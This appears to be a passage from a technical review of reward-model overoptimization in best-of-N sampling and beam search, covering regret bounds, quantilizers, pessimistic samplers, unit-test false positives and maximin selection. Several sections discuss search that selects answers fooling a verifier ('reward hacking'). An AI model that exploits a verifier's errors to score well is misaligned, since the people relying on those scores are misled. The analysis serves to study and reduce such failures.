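Gui and colleagues prove a similar result for graded rewards. If Gaussian noise is greatest at one level of true reward, best-of-N ends up selecting answers at that level, however low it is. A good overall ranking doesn't prevent this. In one simulation, accuracy fell even though the scores had a rank accuracy of 83 percent.

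### What real reward models show

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model were roughly Gaussian, and a search for high-scoring text found only extremely improbable strings with modest scores. Other researchers had already seen overoptimization in practice, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that it is caused by dependence between error and true reward, not by heavy tails. The evidence is indirect because they measured the distribution of scores, not of errors.

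Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five sets of tasks, with up to 32 responses per problem, and knew whether each response was correct. In 59 of the 65 pairings of reward model and task set, responses in the top eighth by score were correct at least as often as responses overall. The six exceptions all involved programming. In three of these, search reduced accuracy from the second response on, and accuracy with 32 responses was 8 to 17 percentage points lower than with one.

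Yano and colleagues went much further, with 10,000 responses to each problem. In 71 percent of cases, the scores of wrong answers had a lower mean and a larger variance than those of right answers, which are the conditions under which accuracy eventually falls. But overall accuracy kept rising. With one reward model, it rose from 33.5 percent with 32 candidates to 39.5 percent with 8,192, even though it fell from 16 to 5 percent on the problems where they identified reward hacking.

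One likely reason is that variance predicts the highest scores poorly. On grade-school math problems, the wrong answers' scores were skewed downward for all six reward models, so much of their extra variance came from scores too low to be selected. In other cases, the crossover may lie beyond 8,192 candidates.

The danger is also hard to detect from scores alone. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the scores' upper tail for each prompt and adapts the selection rule to it, without needing to know which responses are right. Gui and colleagues couldn't run this method on their data, but they tested whether a simpler measure, the spread of the top scores, predicts where limiting N would help. It did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.36 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A measure based on how often the top-scoring responses were right reached 0.98, and ordinary ranking accuracy reached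 0.97, but both require responses already labeled right or wrong.

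## Best-of-N: what can be guaranteed and what has been measured

If a verifier's average error is small, best-of-N has a guarantee that weakens gradually as N grows, because drawing N samples makes any one response at most N times as likely as it is in a single draw. The guarantee can't hold for every N, because enough samples will turn up even the verifier's very rare mistakes.

### How far best-of-N can move from the base model

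Suppose the base model generates response y with probability π(y). Best-of-N can return y only if y is among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N·π(y). Best-of-N therefore cannot make any response more than N times as probable as it was under the base model, whatever scores the verifier gives.

Let P(y) be the probability that best-of-N returns y, and let w(y) = P(y)/π(y), which is at most N. Let e(y) be the verifier's error, the learned score minus the true reward. In this section ε stands for the root-mean-square error on one prompt, so ε² is the average of e(y)² over the base model's responses. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the average error of the response that best-of-N returns:

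E_P|e| = E_π[ w·|e| ] ≤ √( E_π[w²] ) · √( E_π[e²] ) = √( E_π[w²] ) · ε.

The average of w² under the base model equals the average of w under best-of-N, which is at most N. So

E_P|e| ≤ √N · ε.

With ε = 0.05, the returned response has an average error of at most 0.16 for N = 10 and 0.5 for N = 100.

Calculating w more exactly lowers the bound by only about 30 percent. Let u be the share of the base model's responses that score lower than a given response. If there are no ties, w is N·u^(N−1), a formula that Gui and colleagues use in their analysis. The average of w² is then N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2.

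People can estimate ε by labeling samples from the base model, but a large N requires many labels. An error that occurs once in 10,000 responses will usually not appear in a test of 1,000, but it will appear in most best-of-10,000 searches.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, used the same kind of limit to restrict the harm an agent can do when it optimizes an imperfect measure of value. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. This multiplies the probability of every action in the top fraction by 1/q and reduces the rest to zero. For any measure of harm that is never negative,

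expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected harm of the base distribution.

A quantilizer limits the risk of harmful responses even if nobody knows which responses are harmful. If the base model writes something dangerous once in 10,000 responses, a quantilizer with q = 1 percent does so at most once in 100, even if the learned score favors dangerous responses. Best-of-100 has the same guarantee, because it too can multiply a probability by at most 100.

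With q = 1 percent, the quantilizer's choice is on average at the 99.5th percentile by learned score, compared with the 99.0th for best-of-100 under the same limit on harm. Taylor proved that no other method with this limit achieves a higher expected score than the quantilizer.

A program can also use a larger pool safely if it picks at random from a fixed top percentage of the responses. Suppose it samples 10,000 responses and picks one of the 100 with the highest scores. If the model produces a response y with probability π(y), the pool contains 10,000·π(y) copies of y on average, and the program picks each copy with a probability of at most 1/100. The chance of returning y is therefore at most 100·π(y), and this limit holds for a pool of any size if the program always picks from the top 1 percent. Best-of-10,000 can make y up to 10,000 times as likely.

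The guarantee depends on how often the base model does harm. If 5 percent of its responses are harmful, a quantilizer with q = 1 percent has no useful guarantee.

### The regret bound

The returned response can be bad even if the error in its score is small, because the pool may contain nothing better. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) therefore bounds the regret, which is the average true reward of some better policy minus that of best-of-N.

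Their bound depends on policy coverage, which is how well the base model covers the better policy's responses. They measure it with a coefficient C, the ratio of the better policy's probability for a response to the base model's, averaged over the better policy's responses. A higher C means worse coverage. For example, if the base model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, a policy that gives only the base model's right answers makes each of them ten times as probable, so C is 10.

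For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors,

regret ≤ C·log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²),

as long as N is at least a constant times C·log(1/ε). The first term falls as N grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response as good as the better policy's. The second term is the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the error of the response that best-of-N returns, and it grows without limit.

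When answers are either right or wrong, we can derive a similar bound with explicit constants. Let p be the chance that a single sample is right. The pool contains no right answer with probability (1 − p)^N. Otherwise, consider the first right answer in the pool. It is a random draw from the base model's right answers, so its average error is at most ε/√p. The winner's score is at least as high as this answer's, and the winner's own average error is at most √N·ε. It follows that

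accuracy ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^N − ε/√p − √N·ε.

For p = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the third term is 15.8 percentage points, and the bound works out as follows:

| N | Chance that no answer in the pool is right | √N·ε | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 15.8% | 33.5% |
| 30 | 4.2% | 27.4% | 52.6% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 50.0% | 34.2% |
| 200 | almost 0 | 70.7% | 13.5% |
| 300 | almost 0 | 86.6% | none |

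The guaranteed accuracy is highest at N = 30. Beyond about 220 samples it is lower than the 10 percent accuracy of a single sample, and from 284 samples on the bound guarantees nothing. At N = 400, the term √N·ε alone reaches 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for any value of p. These are worst-case bounds, so the real accuracy may be much higher.

### Why the bound can't be much better

Huang and colleagues prove that for every N above a small constant, there is a problem on which best-of-N has a regret of about √(N·ε²), so the growth with √N is not just an artifact of the proof. Suppose, for example, that 99 percent of the base model's responses have a true reward of 0.5 and a learned score of 0.5. The other 1 percent have a true reward of 0, but the verifier scores them very slightly above 0.5. The root-mean-square error is √(0.01 × 0.5²), or 0.05. Best-of-100 returns one of the worthless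 responses 63 percent of the time, and its average true reward is 0.18, compared with 0.495 for a single sample.

No other method can avoid regret completely. Responses that make up 1/C of the base model's output can all have an error of ε√C without raising the root-mean-square error above ε. If those responses are better than the rest by ε√C, the scores may not reflect this. Huang and colleagues show that when C is at least 16, any algorithm that samples from the base model and uses only the learned scores and the model's own probabilities has regret of at least ε√C/4 on some problems.

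Best-of-N doesn't always come close to this limit. If we ignore the logarithm, the two terms of the regret bound balance at

N ≈ (C/ε)^(2/3),

and the regret is then about (C·ε²)^(1/3). For a fixed C, it falls only as ε^(2/3), and Huang and colleagues show that no choice of N does better on every problem. To cut this regret to a tenth, the verifier's error would have to fall by a factor of about 32, whereas for an ideal method a factor of 10 would be enough.

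The gap nearly disappears when answers are either right or wrong. The better policy then raises the probability of every right answer by the same factor, and best-of-N comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible regret if N is about C·log(1/ε). For C = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is 30, as in the table. Best-of-N has difficulty when a better policy strongly favors a few rare responses, which is more likely with graded rewards.

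Even where a good N exists, it varies from prompt to prompt. The same formula gives an N of 6 for a problem the base model solves half the time and 300 for one it solves once in 100 attempts. A program that uses one N for all problems will take too many samples on the easy ones or too few on the hard ones.

### A pessimistic sampler

N does two jobs in best-of-N. It sets how many chances the program has to find a good response, and it also sets how strongly the verifier's errors can affect the choice. Huang and colleagues separate them in an algorithm called InferenceTimePessimism, which has a second parameter, β, for the amount of caution. It works in four steps:

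1. Sample N responses and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ for which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these responses is exactly 1.
3. Give each response the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β). Responses that score below λ get a weight of zero. The highest possible weight is M = (1 − λ)/β, for a score of 1.
4. Sample again, up to N times. Accept each new response with probability equal to its weight divided by M, and return the first one accepted. If the program accepts none, it returns one more random sample.

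In the best-of-4 example, the four cookie solutions have answers 6, 5, 6 and 4.5 and scores 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. If the base model writes each of them a quarter of the time and β = 0.2, the threshold is 0.433 and the weights are 1.33, 1.83, 0.83 and 0, which average 1. The program accepts these solutions with probabilities of 47, 65, 29 and 0 percent, respectively. It returns the right answer, 6, about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a single random sample. Best-of-N returns 5 more often as N grows, so its accuracy falls toward zero, while the program's accuracy stays at about 54 percent.

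The sampler multiplies each response's probability by a weight. The threshold can't be lower than −β, because every weight would then exceed 1. So no weight is higher than 1/β + 1, which is 6 in the example. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the average error of the returned response is at most √6·ε, however many responses the program samples. More samples only bring the result closer to the intended distribution.

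These weights also maximize the expected score minus a penalty of β/2 times the amount by which the average of w² exceeds 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument uses that same average to bound the error. The KL penalty that developers commonly use in training limits the weight on high-scoring responses much less, because its weights are proportional to e^(score/β). With β = 0.1, a response that scores 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that scores 0. The pessimistic sampler never raises a probability by more than a factor of 11 at this β.

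Up to constant factors, the regret of the sampler is at most

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β,

once N is somewhat larger than 1/β. The second term is the price of caution, and the third is the remaining effect of the verifier's errors. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √(C·ε²), which matches the lower bound for any algorithm. The guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows, although accuracy can still fall if it started out above the guaranteed level.

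β is hard to choose because the best value depends on ε and C. Someone who knows neither can set β too low and trust the verifier too much, or set it too high and get little more than a random sample. In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues picked the β that gave the highest accuracy, which required knowing which responses were right.

The choice of objective also matters. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure success by win rate, the chance that a response beats another in a pairwise comparison, because developers usually train and test reward models on such comparisons. Even by this measure, Best-of-N can suffer from overoptimization. They propose a variant and prove that it removes this problem and that earlier methods are suboptimal for win rate.

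### Early measurements

The first results on overoptimization are now mainly of historical interest, because the base models and verifiers were much weaker than current ones. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy fell beyond 400 samples when a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 generated the solutions and a verifier of the same size ranked them. They suggested that a larger search eventually finds solutions that fool the verifier. For ε = 0.05, √N·ε also reaches 1 at N = 400, but this is a coincidence, since they didn't measure ε. They got better results by taking a vote among several of the top-ranked solutions. Like a quantilizer, this avoids relying entirely on the highest score.

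Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the shape of the fall. A large reward model played the part of the true reward, and they trained smaller reward models on its preferences. This let them measure the "true" reward of any response without asking people. For best-of-n, they found that the gain in true reward followed

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β has nothing to do with the sampler's). The formula describes a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to the base model's level at d = α/β.

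The divergence itself depends only on n. It is the average of log w under best-of-n, and w is n·u^(n−1). Since the average of log u is −1/n, the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

So d grows slowly, from 1.18 at n = 10 to 1.90 at 100 and 2.87 at 10,000. If the true reward peaks at d = 2, or about 147 samples, then by the formula best-of-10,000 still has 81 percent of the peak gain, and the gain would not fall to zero until about 24 million samples.

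The measured loss grows much more slowly than the worst case. The term βd² grows roughly with log n, while the theoretical limit on the error grows with √n. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples multiplies √n by 10 but d² by only 2.3. The worst case requires the errors to be concentrated on exactly the samples that best-of-n selects, and the errors of the reward models that Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained were evidently not that concentrated.

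### The curves of 2025

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open reward models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They used GSM8K, the harder MATH collection, and mathematics and chemistry questions from the general knowledge test MMLU. For each problem they generated 20,000 responses and drew smaller pools from them. On GSM8K, when the smallest reward model scored the responses, accuracy first rose and then fell as N grew, while the learned score kept rising. The pessimistic sampler's accuracy did not fall.

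The table shows the percentage improvement over the base model Phi-3-Mini for best-of-8,192 and for the pessimistic sampler with the same budget.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
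| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Best-of-8,192 was worse than a single sample only with the smallest reward model, on two of the three test sets. The quality of the verifier made far more difference than the choice of algorithm. The pessimistic sampler clearly helped with the smallest reward model on GSM8K, but most of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favors the sampler, because Huang and colleagues tuned β but kept N at its maximum, and a smaller N might have avoided much of the damage.

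Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to find the best N directly. They state a theorem that, as N grows, the true reward of best-of-N either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. If so, a program could find the peak by looking for the N at which the true reward stops rising. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, does this using a set of responses for which both the learned score and the true reward are known.

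The theorem is too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded true reward. For example, suppose a response is right if its score is between the 50th and 99th percentiles or in the top 0.01 percent, and wrong otherwise. Best-of-N accuracy is 49 percent with one sample and 93 percent with 6, drops below 6 percent with 500, then climbs to almost 100 percent with 100,000. Gui and colleagues prove a version that does hold. The curve of best-of-N's average true reward against N has no more turning points than the curve of average true reward against score rank. Best-of-N therefore has at most one peak if true reward rises with rank and then falls, but a verifier with a more complicated curve can produce several.

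In their main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used small reward models of 44 million parameters, trained on the preferences of a larger one that stood in for the true reward. Some training runs had a quarter of the preference labels flipped to imitate disagreement among people. The experiment used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell. In others, the learned score conflicted with the true reward from the start, and the best policy was to ignore the learned score.

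They also tested soft best-of-n, which picks a response at random with probability proportional to e^(λ·score). As λ increases, the choice goes from nearly random to ordinary best-of-n. In an artificial test, they reversed the order of the top 5 percent of scores. With about 50 or more samples, the best λ gave a true reward 10 percent higher than ordinary best-of-n. Like HedgeTune and the pessimistic sampler, soft best-of-n needs some true rewards to set its parameter.

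### Verifiers that accept or reject

Unit tests run a program on selected inputs and check its output. They do not rank the programs that pass. The usual method is to keep sampling programs until one passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when some wrong programs also pass.

Suppose a sample is right with probability p, and wrong but able to pass with probability f. If the right programs always pass, the first program to pass is right with probability

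p/(p + f),

no matter how long the search runs. With p = 10 percent and f = 1 percent, this is 91 percent. On a harder task with p = 0.1 percent and the same f, it is 9 percent. More samples can't improve these figures, but they can't lower them either, because the search doesn't look for the program with the most inflated score. It takes the first one that passes.

Stroebl and colleagues generated at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Weaker models produced more false positives, wrong programs that passed the original tests. For several of these models, even unlimited sampling would not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. One typical false positive turned decimals into whole numbers and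 passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

They also counted the harm done by false positives. When a wrong program that passed did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit on attempts was 5 or fewer for all four models tested, even though sampling was free. When the harm was great enough, it was best to make no attempts.

This limit comes from mixing easy and hard tasks. On a single task with penalty c for a false positive, every further attempt is worthwhile if p is greater than c·f and harmful if p is smaller. But the kind of task isn't known in advance. Suppose half the tasks have p = 50 percent and no false positives, and the other half have p = 0.1 percent and f = 1 percent. With c = 4, the best limit is four attempts. By then the program has solved 94 percent of the easy tasks, so nearly all further attempts would go to hard tasks, where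 a false positive is ten times as likely as a right answer. With a limit of 100 attempts, the average result is worse than not trying.

An exact final check, such as a proof checker, has f = 0, so this limit doesn't apply and the only downside of more attempts is the extra computation.

### Does the fall still appear?

In some tests from 2026, accuracy still falls as N grows, but more often it keeps rising up to the largest N tested. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K rises and then falls with ordinary best-of-N. It also argues against staying too close to the base model's typical responses, because a cautious rule can pass over slightly unusual responses that are better.

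Yano and colleagues give full results for four reward models, all near the top of a recent ranking. With each of them, overall accuracy rose even though accuracy fell on the problems where reward hacking occurred.

Gui and colleagues ran a controlled test with 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They tested four reward models on GSM8K and on 500 problems from MATH, and found no statistically clear fall in accuracy as N increased when the reward model was given both question and answer. When the Tulu-3 reward model was given only the answer, accuracy on the MATH problems peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower at N = 256. With a placeholder where the question had been, the fall shrank to less than a point and was no longer statistically clear, so the missing question alone doesn't explain the larger fall, and the unusual input format probably contributed.

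Their only clear case of accuracy rising and then falling with normal inputs was in programming. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy on MBPP peaked at N = 2 and was 5.9 points lower at N = 32.

The base models in these tests had at most a few tens of billions of parameters, and several date from 2024 or earlier. The results may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026, which write more convincing wrong answers but may also have better verifiers.

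Because the fall affects only some problems, choosing N separately for each would help. Yano and colleagues do this without labels. After at least 32 samples, their program fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the right answers. If the other curve is wider, the program estimates the N at which the highest-scoring wrong answer will overtake the highest-scoring right one, and stops there. The assumption about the means was correct for 89 percent of the problems.

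With a budget of 8,192 samples, this rule saved 21 to 32 percent of the samples and changed overall accuracy by less than one point. On the problems with reward hacking, it raised accuracy from 4.9 to 8.6 percent with one reward model and from 5.7 to 11.6 percent with another. With 32 samples, accuracy on these problems had been 15.7 and 19.0 percent with the same two models, so the rule prevented only part of the loss from the larger budget.

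When labeled problems are available, a simpler method works better. Gui and colleagues split theirs in half, used one half to detect harmful high scores and choose a maximum N, and tested that limit on the other. Across all 65 pairings of reward model and task set, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 points compared with always using 32 samples. In the six programming cases where high scores were a bad sign, it raised accuracy by 9 points.

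## Beam search with step-level verifiers

Beam search uses the verifier at every step to discard the lowest-scoring partial solutions, whereas best-of-N uses it only once, after every candidate is complete. In beam search, one early scoring error can therefore remove every path to the right answer. Even an exact final check doesn't help then, because no correct solution remains among the candidates.

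### How a beam search loses a solution

Suppose the program scores four first lines for the cookie problem and keeps the two with the highest scores. The verifier gives 0.8 to "20 cookies in a batch", 0.7 to "6 dozen", 0.6 to "8 dozen" and 0.5 to "24 cookies in a batch". The first two are both wrong, and every later line builds on them. Even if the verifier makes no further mistakes, the search ends with answers such as 5 and 4.5, unless the base model corrects itself.

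A beam search that keeps b partial solutions discards every good one as soon as b bad ones outscore them all. A* would have kept all four lines on its open list. It might have expanded the two wrong ones first, but "8 dozen" would still have been on the list when they led nowhere. The proof that A* finds the best path relies on keeping these unexpanded alternatives.

Best-first search keeps every partial solution and always continues the one with the highest score. It can therefore return to a partial solution that beam search would have discarded, but this helps only if it does so before its budget runs out. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) compared the two methods. On GSM8K, best-first search answered 82.4 percent of the problems correctly and beam search 82.8 percent, although best-first search generated 1.6 times as much text. On MATH, the two generated about the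 same amount of text, and best-first search scored 38.2 percent to beam search's 37.8. One reason best-first search had no clear advantage is that the verifier often gave very different scores to different correct solutions of the same problem, especially a hard one. The search therefore kept switching between branches and left many of them unfinished.

### Beam search against independent attempts

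In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of beam search and best-of-N, using a version of Google's PaLM 2 and a PRM on 500 MATH problems. Beam search was clearly better at small budgets but often fell below best-of-N as the budget approached 256 generations. On the easiest two-fifths of the problems, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew. On the next two-fifths it stayed ahead of best-of-N, and on the hardest fifth neither method made much progress. Some of the solutions beam search found ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long.

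Beam search can fail because it loses the correct solutions or because it finds them and then chooses a wrong one. Accuracy counts both failures together. Yu and colleagues isolated the first by measuring the solve rate, which counts a problem as solved if any finished solution is correct. With an exact final check, as in theorem proving, the solve rate equals accuracy.

Two base models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, were trained and then tested on GSM8K and 500 MATH problems. One verifier was a value model, and the other was a process reward model (PRM) trained on a public dataset of automatically labeled steps. At sample size b, beam search kept b partial solutions and compared 8b candidates at every step, while repeated sampling made b independent attempts.

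On GSM8K, beam search with the PRM beat repeated sampling by more than 20 points at sample size 1, but it had fallen behind by the time the sample size reached 16 and trailed by about 5 points at 32. The losses on MATH were much larger. The table shows the solve rate of beam search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath. For each of the last two rows, Yu and colleagues left problems of that row's level out of the training data.

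| MATH problems | Value model, size 1 | Value model, size 32 | PRM, size 1 | PRM, size 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, not in training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
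| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The comparison gives beam search an advantage, because it generated roughly eight times as much text at each sample size. Some of its lead at size 1 must come from that extra text, and it still trailed at size 32.

Part of beam search's disadvantage against independent sampling would remain even if the verifier gave random scores. Each finished solution would then be as likely to be correct as an independent sample, but many would share a beginning and fail together. If a single attempt succeeds 5 percent of the time, at least one of 32 independent attempts succeeds 81 percent of the time. If all 32 solutions start from the same wrong first line, almost none of them will be correct.

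The results for hard problems seem to contradict those of Snell and colleagues, who found that beam search helped on fairly hard ones. The different measures probably explain much of the disagreement. Repeated sampling may produce a correct solution to more of the hard problems, but best-of-N still has to select it from many wrong ones. Snell and colleagues also gave both methods the same number of generations, and they defined difficulty by how often their own base model succeeded.

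### How often the verifier drops every valid path

Yu and colleagues then looked for the step where each failed search went wrong, in searches that used the value model to keep 8 of 64 candidates. In 77 to 89 percent of the failures, depending on the base model and test set, the candidates included valid paths but the search discarded all of them. In the rest, the base model had produced no valid path at some step.

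These percentages depend on the test for validity. A path counted as valid if at least one of 4 trial completions succeeded on GSM8K, or one of 16 on MATH. A path that succeeds 5 percent of the time passes this test 19 percent of the time with 4 completions and 56 percent with 16. The test therefore rejects some paths that occasionally succeed and passes others that would probably have failed, so keeping a valid path would not always have solved the problem.

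When Yu and colleagues kept 8 survivors and generated more candidates, the solve rate did not improve and sometimes fell. They also examined the first step alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, more problems had a valid first step among them, but how often the verifier kept one rose only slightly, leveled off or declined.

They also chose the survivors at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(score/T). With T = 10 and scores between 0 and 1, a candidate that scores 1 is only about 1.1 times as likely to survive as one that scores 0. This nearly uniform random selection kept a valid path more often than choosing the top 8 did, by 6.1 points on MATH and by 11.2 points on Level 5 problems when training excluded that level.

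The verifier's scores may still contain useful information, because this measure requires only one valid candidate to survive. If 16 of the 64 candidates are valid, 8 random picks include at least one valid candidate 91 percent of the time, while the verifier's top 8 may all contain the same mistake. Yu and colleagues measured the effect only on single selection steps, so it isn't clear how much a whole search would gain. They also didn't test larger verifiers, and they suspect that noisy training labels made their PRM worse than the value model.

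### A lower bound on the chance of choosing a dead end

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) calculate how likely a noisy verifier is to choose badly. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the right answer; otherwise, it is a dead end.

They assume that each score is the sum of three parts:

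learned score = true value + bias + noise.

The bias can differ between partial solutions but never exceeds a fixed limit. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and is independent for each candidate.

Start with a beam of width 1, which keeps only the top-scoring candidate. Suppose there are n₁ viable candidates and n₀ dead ends. Let Γ be the largest lead, before noise, that any viable candidate has over any dead end. Now set a cutoff at λ above the best viable candidate's score before noise. If every viable candidate stays below the cutoff and at least one dead end exceeds it, the search picks a dead end. All the viable candidates stay below the cutoff if their noise is at most λ, and a dead end is sure to exceed it if its noise is more than Γ + λ. So for every λ,

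P(dead end) ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^n₁ · [ 1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^n₀ ],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below x.

When one viable candidate leads nine dead ends by 2σ, the best choice of λ gives a lower bound of 15 percent on the chance that a dead end scores highest. With 99 dead ends, the bound is 45 percent. If every dead end trails by exactly 2σ, the true chances are 33 and 68 percent, so the bound is loose but correctly rises with the number of dead ends. A weak base model increases the risk because it produces fewer viable candidates and more dead ends.

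The risk accumulates with depth because the search must keep at least one viable candidate at every step. If the chance of losing all viable candidates is at least δ at each step, the chance of still having one after T steps is at most (1 − δ)^T. With δ = 2 percent and T = 30, the step limit in Joo and Klabjan's experiments, this upper bound is 55 percent. The risk accumulates even if the risk per step doesn't grow. Joo and Klabjan in fact assume that the verifier's errors shrink as the solution nears its end.

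A beam of width w fails only if at least w dead ends outscore every viable candidate. In the example with 99 dead ends, widening the beam from 1 to 4 lowers the bound on the chance of failure from 45 to 28 percent and the true chance from 68 to about 42 percent. The risk still accumulates from step to step.

Adding candidates sometimes made the search worse. This can happen only if the verifier's errors favor dead ends, for example if it overrates many similar ones. As with best-of-N, noise that is independent and equally strong for all candidates can't explain the decline.

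### Penalizing similar candidates

Joo and Klabjan's remedy targets this shared bias. They assume that the verifier makes similar errors on similar partial solutions, and they choose the survivors whose total value is highest in the worst case, a rule they call maximin selection. The program maximizes

(sum of the survivors' scores) − B · √( Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ ).

Kᵢⱼ measures the similarity of survivors i and j, from 0 for unrelated texts to 1 for identical ones. The sum includes each survivor paired with itself. B limits how large and how variable the verifier's errors can be, and Joo and Klabjan prove that the second term then equals the largest possible error in the total score. The penalty is B·m for m identical survivors, because their errors are equal and add up, but only B·√m for m unrelated ones.

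Suppose two versions of "20 cookies in a batch" score 0.90 and 0.88, and "8 dozen" scores 0.80. Ordinary beam search with two survivors keeps both versions of the mistake. Under maximin selection with B = 0.3, that pair is worth 1.78 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.18, while the first version and "8 dozen" are together worth 1.70 − 0.3 × √2, or about 1.28, so the correct line is kept. If "8 dozen" scored much lower, it would be dropped, because the penalty can only make up for a small gap in scores.

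Joo and Klabjan tested the rule with two small base models and a PRM with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the two larger test sets. The budget is the maximum number of solutions in progress at once.

| Base model | Test set | Budget | Best-of-N | Beam search | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 16 | 87.3 | 87.4 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 64 | 88.4 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
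| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 16 | 75.2 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 64 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GSM8K | 16 | 89.3 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GSM8K | 64 | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH | 16 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH | 64 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

The paper reports that maximin selection improves on ordinary beam search by an average of 17 to 35 percent in relative terms, but its table of results gives lower averages, from 3 to 28 percent. Most of the improvement comes from two AIME competitions with only 30 problems each, where doubling the score from 4.4 to 8.9 percent means solving about one more problem. On GSM8K and MATH, the change ranged from −0.2 to +4.4 points. The paper counts maximin selection as best in 14 of 16 settings, but four of those 14 are ties.

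The method added less than 1 percent to the running time and needed no training. Its weak point is that the true value of B is unknown. Joo and Klabjan estimate it from how much the scores vary within a solution, and they describe this as a heuristic, so the proven worst case may not cover the real errors.

A further test on 100 MATH problems added Gaussian noise to the step scores. With a standard deviation of 1, beam search lost 12.7 percent of its accuracy and maximin selection lost 1.4 percent. With a standard deviation of 3, the losses were 16.9 and 5.4 percent. Noise that strong should hide most differences between step scores, so much of maximin selection's remaining accuracy probably came from the base model and the variety of the surviving candidates. On the full set of 500 problems, a single solution from the same base model was already right 70.4 percent of the time without any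 search.

Wang and colleagues merge partial solutions that mean the same thing, such as "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7". On GSM8K, this made best-first search generate almost two-thirds less text and raised its accuracy from 82.4 to 83.6 percent. Beam search's accuracy rose by only 0.4 points. Training the verifier to give steadier scores and averaging several verifiers helped beam search more, raising its accuracy from 82.8 to 84.6 percent.

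### A guarantee for beam search without a learned guide

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* proves a regret bound for beam search, but for a version in which the reward model scores only finished responses. For each partial response it has kept, the algorithm samples N next tokens from the base model and estimates their probabilities from their frequencies. It then keeps the b partial responses with the highest estimated probability.

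Even without a learned guide, the search can permanently discard the best response. Suppose the next token of the best response always has a probability of 1/C. The paper constructs a base model for which ordinary beam search loses the best response at least half the time if the number of samples N is at most C²/16, or 156 for C = 50. This happens because of sampling error. A token that appears once in 100 samples gets an estimated probability of 1 percent, even if its real probability is one in a million, and enough of these overestimates can displace the right token. The construction requires far more than C⁴ possible tokens, which is over 6 million for C = 50, so it fits a choice among whole reasoning steps better than a choice among the tokens of a real model.

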